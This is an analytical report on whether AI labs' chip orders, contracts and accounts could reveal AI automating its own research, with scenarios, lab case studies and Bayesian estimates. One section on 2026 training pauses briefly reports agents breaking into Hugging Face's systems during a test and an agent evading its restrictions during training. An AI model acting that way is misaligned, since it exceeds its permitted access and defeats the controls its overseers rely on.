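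Cautious managers might also wait to see whether the acceleration lasts. Suppose training involves two processes that each take half the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and even cutting its compute use to zero would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A manager who signed a five-year lease because of a growth spurt could still be paying for it long after research had slowed again.

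Secrecy is a weaker reason for a lab to stop buying, since a larger order would look much like other labs' larger orders. A lab that wants to hide its progress might prefer contracts of a year or less, which suppliers can leave out of their published backlogs.

### Why purchases might move early

A lab in a hurry would probably start with capacity it could use immediately, as Anthropic did with SpaceX's machines. Chips that arrive in 18 months may come too late to speed up the research loop, whereas a rented cluster can help right away.

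The lab could also bid more for chips. If an extra chip now brings 8.6 times as much progress, and the lab values progress as before, it could sensibly pay up to 8.6 times the old price. It could then outbid ordinary cloud customers for whatever capacity was available, and perhaps persuade a rival to give some up. Rental prices would react sooner than any company's accounts, but they had already surged in October 2026, so an observer would need to find one lab paying far more than the others.

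Better agents might help a lab raise money before they produce sales. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop, in which better AI brings in revenue or investment, and the money buys compute for the next improvement. They expect this loop to be slower than the software one. They also describe labs' budgets as financed largely by investors' expectations. That description no longer fits Anthropic well, because its customers have covered most of its costs, but it does fit a start-up with no product.

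Early buying would still be ambiguous evidence, because labs that don't expect AI research to speed itself up on fixed hardware also have to buy. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes no such software-only loop and concludes that the length of task AI can complete grows in proportion to compute. Under OpenAI's projections of its compute, AI would manage month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability seven years later than the recent trend suggests. A lab that believed this would have a strong reason to buy more hardware.

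### How fast could a loop go?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts when AI can replace each researcher at a lab with 30 equally capable agents, each thinking 30 times as fast. That gives the lab 900 times as much research labour. Forethought used surveys of AI researchers and simple economic models to estimate how much faster software would then improve. Most of the results fell between 10 and 28 times the recent pace. Forethought chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, because weaker AI would already have made the easy improvements.

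Forethought assumes that software has produced half of recent AI progress and hardware the other half. If hardware is fixed and software improves eight times as fast, a year therefore brings about four years of ordinary AI progress. Whether the pace rises further depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. At Forethought's median values, each doubling of software quality takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before, so most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump.

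Forethought gives these odds, which apply only if AI has fully automated the research:

| Progress at the recent rate | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

The authors put little faith in the exact numbers. They set ρ at zero, which removes any absolute compute limit, though they lowered some estimates to allow for scarce experiments. They also assume that nobody pauses to check that the new models are safe. In a separate estimate that does allow for a compute limit, Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware. That is about five years of progress at recent rates, so the two sets of odds are roughly consistent.

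Other forecasters are more doubtful. According to Cunningham and colleagues, experts surveyed in 2025 gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and a group with strong forecasting records gave 8 per cent. Both groups' estimates are lower partly because they were also judging whether AI would automate research by then.

### Three races between a loop and an order

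The table gives three scenarios for a hypothetical listed American lab whose agents take over its research on 1 January 2028. The scenarios differ in how soon the lab completes three years' worth of progress. Managers notice sooner in the faster ones because the change is more obvious. The dates for noticing and ordering are invented. The reporting dates use today's quarterly deadlines, and new capacity arrives 12 months after the order, the short end of Anthropic's range. The reason for the order becomes public 98 days after the report, the time Broadcom took to name its mystery customer.

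| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress compared with recent years | 3 times as fast | 6 times as fast | 18 times as fast |
| Managers notice | May 2028 | March 2028 | February 2028 |
| Lab signs a large order | August 2028 | May 2028 | March 2028 |
| Order appears in the accounts | mid-November 2028 | mid-August 2028 | mid-May 2028 |
| Outsiders learn the reason | late February 2029 | late November 2028 | late August 2028 |
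| Three years' progress complete | end of December 2029 | end of December 2028 | end of April 2028 |
| First new capacity arrives | August 2029 | May 2029 | March 2029 |

In the slow version, an outsider learns something useful in time. The chip order becomes public when the lab has made about 1.3 years' worth of progress, and the order's purpose becomes public ten months before the lab completes all three years' worth. If the supplier delivers on schedule, the new chips also arrive before the end and could speed up the last few months.

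The medium version is a borderline case. By the time the accounts appear in mid-August, the lab has made nearly two years' worth of progress. The reason for the order comes out about six weeks before the end, too late to revise a law or negotiate anything with the lab. An analyst who guessed the reason correctly in August would have four and a half months, but customer demand could also explain the total in the accounts.

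In the fast version, the accounts appear two weeks after the three years' worth of progress is complete, and the explanation almost four months after. Stricter disclosure rules wouldn't help much, because even if the lab had to announce the order within four business days, it would already have made more than two of the three years' progress. If the United States had adopted half-yearly reporting by then, the order could stay out of the accounts until mid-August. Forethought's odds make progress at least this fast about twice as likely as progress between the medium and fast versions.

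In the fast version, outsiders have the best chance of noticing the speed-up from evidence that doesn't depend on the lab's financial accounts. The lab might rent a cluster in February, tighten its customers' usage limits or start raising money, and reporters might hear of it within days. But labs have done all of these things for ordinary commercial reasons.

Managers who foresaw the loop could have placed an order in January 2027, and it would have been public by May, which gives outsiders plenty of time in all three versions. But the order would have appeared alongside many others of similar size, more than seven months before there was any acceleration to connect it with.

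### The hardware would not really stay fixed

Fixed hardware is a simplifying assumption, but real labs would keep receiving chips they had ordered long before. Forethought calls the assumption conservative and expects compute to keep growing during a loop, which would add to the progress from software.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips doubles every seven months. At that rate, a lab's compute would grow about 1.5-fold during the four months of the fast version, 3.3-fold during the twelve months of the medium version, and nearly 11-fold during the two years of the slow version. Assuming fixed hardware is therefore tolerable for a very fast loop but badly wrong for a slow one.

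Arriving chips also reduce the need for a new order. If the lab with 100 units of labour and ρ = −0.2 increases its compute from 1 to 3.3 units under contracts it signed earlier, its research runs about 14 times as fast as at the start instead of 6 times, and its top speed rises from 32 to about 105 times the starting speed. An extra chip is then worth 5.5 times what it was before the loop instead of 8.6 times, so the lab still wants more hardware, but less urgently.

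This lab's spending on compute would more than triple in 2028, but its managers would have chosen the hardware in 2026 or 2027, before its AI research began speeding itself up. An outsider could easily mistake the increase for the lab's response to a breakthrough.

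## Can research progress be told apart from customer demand and easy money?

A lab's spending would be good evidence about its research if big spenders usually made fast progress and small spenders usually didn't. Meta and DeepSeek don't fit that pattern.

### Meta and DeepSeek

Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 was about $72 billion, roughly ten times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that year. The comparison is crude, because Meta was buying assets that last for years and also run its advertising business, while Anthropic mostly rents. Even so, Meta got little for the money at first. In March 2026, it was not among the six companies in the top tier of Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

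On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first leading-edge model under its new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. According to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth with 52 points. Google's and OpenAI's best models tied at 57, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 53. So a year after Llama 4 failed, Meta was one point behind Anthropic's best public model. The hardware probably helped, but Meta had also paid about $14 billion for a stake in Wang's company, Scale AI, and recruited rivals' researchers at very high salaries. The ranking also slightly overstated Meta's position, because Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, the day before and decided not to release it.

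DeepSeek, a Chinese lab funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, had strong results while visibly spending far less. Its R1 model, released on 20 January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A week after R1 appeared, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors wondered whether labs would need so many chips.

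DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers the rent for a single successful training run. It excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek said in its report, earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent about $1.6 billion in total on servers and had access to around 50,000 chips of the H800's generation. The server figure is nearly 300 times larger, mostly because it covers the price of all the machines, but it is still only 4 per cent of Meta's capital expenditure in 2024. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek trained on the answers of OpenAI's models, in which case a rival had paid for part of the work.

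Financial evidence would have given almost no warning of R1. DeepSeek had taken no outside investment, so there was no funding round to report. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 2,048 H800 chips would have cost $61 million, less than 0.2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of late 2024.

By March 2026 DeepSeek had fallen slightly behind the leaders. Stanford HAI gives its Arena rating as 1,424, against 1,503 for Anthropic. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so a 79-point gap means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61 per cent of the time. Modest hardware may have begun to hold DeepSeek back, or richer labs may have copied its methods and run them on more chips.

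Spending didn't predict how the leading companies ranked either. OpenAI paid Microsoft about $17 billion in 2025, more than twice Anthropic's entire compute bill, but its rating in March was 22 points lower than Anthropic's. Much of OpenAI's compute went to answering questions from ChatGPT's many users, and total spending doesn't separate that use from research.

Meta is evidence that a lab with weak research may well place huge chip orders, and DeepSeek is evidence that a lab with strong research may place small ones. Both cases push the likelihood ratio of a large order toward 1, which makes such an order weaker evidence of research progress. Two companies are too few to show how often the link between spending and research fails.

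### Did Anthropic's orders follow its automated research?

Anthropic has published a figure for how much of its research AI does, which outsiders can compare with its contracts. The Anthropic R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its research work using internal records, including Slack messages. Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, and none of it had reached AL5.

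Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. It is only an indication, because the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A lab could give Claude a quarter of its tasks without finishing them any sooner.

The table lists Anthropic's main orders between the two readings and shortly after the second. The last column gives the most recent run rate the company had made public.

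| Date in 2026 | Order | Announced run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Google and Broadcom: several gigawatts, starting in 2027 | over $30 billion |
| 20 April | Amazon: over $100 billion in ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts | over $30 billion |
| 6 May | SpaceX: 300 megawatts, available within weeks | over $47 billion (during May) |
| Late August | Nscale: $45 billion in six years, for 460 megawatts | over $47 billion |
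| About 1 September | Lambda: $35 billion as first reported, for about 350 megawatts | over $47 billion |
| September | Gas-fired generators: 1.7 gigawatts, about $3.4 billion | over $47 billion |

The date of the Amazon commitment comes from a tracker by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* (De Andres, 2026) gives the terms of the Amazon, Nscale and Lambda deals. The generator order is the least certain, because neither company had confirmed it when The News International published *Anthropic secures major generator deal for AI data centers*.

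Customer growth explains the spring orders without reference to the index, because Anthropic needed more chips whatever its researchers were doing. When it announced the Google and Broadcom deal, Anthropic (2026) said that its run rate had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that the number of customers spending over $1 million a year had doubled in less than two months to more than 1,000. It was also struggling to keep its service running. Ji (2026), in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, reported that its core services had recently been available about 99.1 per cent of the time, which would mean nearly 80 hours of downtime a year.

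When the SpaceX capacity arrived, Anthropic gave much of it to customers. It doubled the five-hour usage limits for its coding agent, Claude Code, and dropped a peak-hour restriction, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the rush of contracts to unexpected demand for Claude Code and for Cowork, another Anthropic agent.

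Customer demand was enough to justify Anthropic's orders of late August, though the link is less clear here. Anthropic signed up for about $80 billion of capacity in roughly a week, during a quarter in which its revenue growth slowed to 45 per cent. thezvi thinks its models had done poorly for a while compared with its rivals'. Claude was also leading a quarter of the research, so an observer who knew the index could reasonably have suspected that researchers wanted the chips. But growth of 45 per cent a quarter still multiplies revenue more than fourfold in a year, and Anthropic was buying expensive short-term capacity at the time because it had too little.

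Agents probably didn't use enough compute themselves to matter much. If each of the roughly 30,000 working in August used $10 of compute an hour, an invented figure, they would cost $2.6 billion a year, or about 7 per cent of what Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a report from Anthropic that Claude's sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, and more chips wouldn't help agents that are waiting for people. The estimate leaves out the experiments that agents launch, which could easily cost more than the agents.

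Sales and automated research have a common cause. When a model gets better at programming, Anthropic sells more Claude Code subscriptions and also uses the model for more of its own programming. So even when revenue explains a chip order, the revenue may result from the same improvement that is automating research.

Two readings of the index are too few to separate these causes, because automation, revenue and orders all rose between them. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly, which should help. A quarter in which the index jumped, sales stalled and orders still grew would be much better evidence than anything in the table.

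### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's research slowed in July and September 2026 for reasons unrelated to sales. During a test in July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models with tools after an agent in a training run got around its restrictions.

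Anthropic's orders didn't shrink or slip around the time of its pause, as some should have if they closely followed its research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic seals $44 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* reports the Lambda agreement and dates the Nscale one to the week before, so the company signed both at about the time it disclosed the pause. The ceiling on its contract with SpaceX rose by $36 billion between the September draft of the prospectus and late October. UA.News reports that Anthropic began signing commitments for its Anthropic Direct data centres around 30 September.

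OpenAI's pauses had no visible effect on its fundraising. It was reportedly seeking a higher valuation a few days after the second pause began than in mid-September, and that figure fell only after the stock market dropped in November. In October OpenAI told investors to expect faster growth. Its plan to spend more on compute dates from July, so it can't show a reaction either way.

Some of this insensitivity comes from the contracts, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. The pauses were also short. If a lab spends $10 billion a quarter on compute and leaves a fifth of its chips idle for three weeks (the fifth is invented), the idle capacity is worth about $460 million. The lab still owes that money, so its accounts don't change, and it can let customers use the chips in the meantime.

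Labs mostly can't cut existing orders, so the pauses are a weak test of whether they would. The pauses are a better test of new orders, which a nervous manager could have postponed. Anthropic's managers didn't, presumably because the hardware would arrive long after training had restarted. Anthropic could have adjusted short-notice rentals fastest, yet it spent $5 billion on them in the quarter of its pause, so the pause must have freed little capacity compared with what customers wanted.

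Managers' views about how fast research should go don't seem to affect orders much either. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Anthropic reportedly ordered the 1.7 gigawatts of generators the same month. He had no reason to cancel the order, since he wasn't proposing that Anthropic slow down alone. But an outsider who took it as a sign of the pace he wanted would have wrongly concluded that he wanted research to speed up.

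### Who is paying for the chips?

A lab may also order more simply because someone is willing to finance it. The Lambda deal is an example. Hut 8, a data-centre developer, announced in July that an unnamed customer had leased part of its Texas site for 15 years, at a base value of $19.6 billion. The tenant turned out to be Nvidia. De Andres reports that Nvidia has also invested in Lambda and supplies its chips, and that Lambda rents the resulting capacity to Anthropic, in which Nvidia later bought shares. Nvidia is therefore a landlord, shareholder and supplier in the same chain, and it gains when companies in the chain order more hardware. Hut 8's July announcement alone gave readers no way to connect the lease to Anthropic.

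Besides Broadcom's convertible notes, UA.News lists potential financing from two other suppliers: $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. When finance is this easy to get, a lab can sign contracts it would otherwise have had to refuse, even if its research hasn't changed.

thezvi puts Anthropic's cash flow at plus $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so easy money did not pay for its compute in that period. Investors' cash still matters because a supplier will more readily sign a ten-year contract with a cash-rich customer. The best check for easy money is to compare labs. Easy money should raise orders at weak and strong labs together, and new orders should dry up everywhere when markets fall. If one lab's orders kept growing through a slump while its rivals' shrank, the cause would be something specific to that lab.

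### Patterns that would be harder to explain away

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, and several of them are financial. Number 13 is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Total spending includes staff, compute and everything else. As agents take over work that people used to do, a larger share of it should go to the chips that run the agents.

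A hypothetical lab that spends $6 billion a year on research compute and $3 billion on staff and other costs has a capital share of 67 per cent. If agents take over much of the work and compute spending doubles, the share rises to 80 per cent. But a single larger training run costing an extra $6 billion would also raise it to 80 per cent, without any automation. If chip rents rose by half and the lab bought the same amount as before, the share would rise from 67 to 75 per cent. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the share can rise for these other reasons, and add that waste would also raise it.

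Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of how this share has changed. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's research and development spending rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. It estimates that the compute used for training, research and internal work also rose about fivefold. These rounded figures suggest that the capital share hardly changed, and so that spending on staff and other costs grew about as fast as spending on chips. This is mild evidence against the idea that agents were replacing researchers by June, though Anthropic could also have been hiring fast and paying its staff more because each of them now achieved more.

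Any lab could calculate its own capital share from its accounts. Outsiders mostly can't, because a listed company has to report its research spending but not how much of it went on compute. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the figure to governments in confidence, perhaps as an industry-wide total. A total would protect trade secrets but make a change at a single lab harder to see. If five labs of equal size each had a share of 70 per cent and one jumped to 90, the average would rise only to 74.

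A second pattern is research compute growing faster than serving compute. Larger training runs, cheaper serving or a chip shortage could all produce it, as with Anthropic's half-year accounts. Measure 12 in Chan and colleagues is more exact because it splits compute by activity. The useful comparison is between internal inference, the compute that runs a lab's own agents, and the compute that answers customers. A sales boom would lower internal inference's share of the total. A huge training run would leave the comparison unchanged because training is counted separately.

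This measure can also mislead because a lab's salespeople, lawyers and automated monitors use its models too. Anthropic passes every action of its research agents through such a monitor. The measure could also miss a real software-only loop, because better software would let the agents do more on the same chips.

A lab could produce figures for how much of its compute goes to its own work and how much to customers. Anthropic has already sorted some of its compute by purpose. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research went to safety work. A cloud supplier would find it much harder to separate the two uses, since an agent working for Anthropic looks much the same from the outside as one working for a customer. The evaluators Anthropic plans to embed in the company are the outsiders best placed to see the split. According to Ghaffary,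 they will have access comparable to employees'.

Outsiders can at least estimate the third pattern, compute spending that grows faster than research staff. Annual reports give the total number of employees, while job sites and professional networks show roughly how many are researchers. Anthropic's compute spending nearly quadrupled in a year, so the company would fit this pattern unless its research staff grew at least as fast. But the pattern is common. Whitfill and Wu found that labs bought more compute per employee as compute got cheaper, years before agents could do research.

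Staff numbers can also be a misleading sign of progress. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable shortly before full automation, because people will be doing the few things that AI can't. A lab close to automating its own research might therefore be hiring as fast as it could.

The fourth pattern is renting chips at short notice for a high price. Because new chips and data centers have long lead times, a lab whose research has suddenly sped up would naturally rent first, but so would a lab with too many customers. The price alone is hard to interpret. Anthropic's first deal with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month for 300 megawatts, would cost $50 million per megawatt a year, about three times the $16 million it will pay Nscale. The difference doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic was desperate, because the SpaceX payments may cover more machines than the companies announced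 in May, and the two contracts are for different chips.

How the lab uses the chips afterwards is more revealing, and customers can see it in their usage limits. In May Anthropic loosened those limits, as a company short of serving capacity would. If a lab rented chips at three times the usual price and kept its customers' limits tight, demand would be a much weaker explanation, though the lab might be training a big model to meet a deadline.

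The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Pattern | AI research speeding itself up | Booming sales | Easy money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute's share of research spending | Rises | Little change | Unclear, since labs also hire |
| Internal agents' compute compared with customers' | Rises | Falls | Little change |
| Research compute per researcher | Rises, unless the lab is hiring to fill gaps | Little change | Unclear |
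| Expensive short-notice rentals | Yes, with customers' limits still tight | Yes, with limits loosening | Yes, at many labs at once |

The second row separates the explanations best, but labs guard that information most closely. Better reporting would still leave a timing problem. Chan and colleagues warn that most of their measures record automation that has already happened. They also describe a lab that has automated nearly everything except one task still done by humans, such as choosing the direction of research. Its figures would suggest heavy automation while progress stayed ordinary. Automating that last task might then speed up research enormously but barely change the figures.

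### How much should an outsider's opinion change?

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 labs, or 5 per cent, have a software-only loop under way. Labs with a loop have a 60 per cent chance of a surge in orders, and the others have a 50 per cent chance because sales are booming. We would then expect surges at 30 labs with a loop and 475 without. The chance that a lab with a surge has a loop is therefore 30 out of 505, or about 6 per cent.

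Suppose that half the labs with a loop state publicly that AI is speeding up their research, and that only 5 per cent of the others do. Then 25 labs with a loop and 47.5 without one make the statement, so the chance that a lab making it has a loop is 25 divided by 72.5, or about 34 per cent. The table adds two more kinds of evidence, each time starting from a 5 per cent chance that a lab has a loop.

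| Evidence | Probability with a loop | Probability without | Chance of a loop afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge in orders | 60% | 50% | 6% |
| Internal agents' compute grows far faster than customers' | 40% | 8% | 21% |
| Direct statement | 50% | 5% | 34% |
| No such statement | 50% | 95% | 3% |

On these figures, 13 independent surges in orders would change an observer's estimate as much as one statement. But one lab's contracts are never independent, because they all depend on the same sales forecast. A surge and a statement together raise the chance to about 39 per cent, slightly more than the statement alone does.

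The result depends heavily on how often labs without a loop make the same statement. If a quarter of them did, the statement would raise the chance that a lab has a loop to only about 10 per cent, but if 1 per cent did, it would raise the chance to 72 per cent. Anthropic's "may imminently meet" warning appeared before such claims were common in prospectuses. If the warning pleases investors, other labs will have a reason to copy it, and later warnings will be weaker evidence even if they use the same words.

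The conclusion also depends on how likely the observer thought a loop was to begin with. An observer who starts at 20 per cent would be at 23 per cent after the surge in orders and 71 per cent after the statement. Two people can therefore agree on how reliable a prospectus is and still disagree about whether a loop has probably begun.
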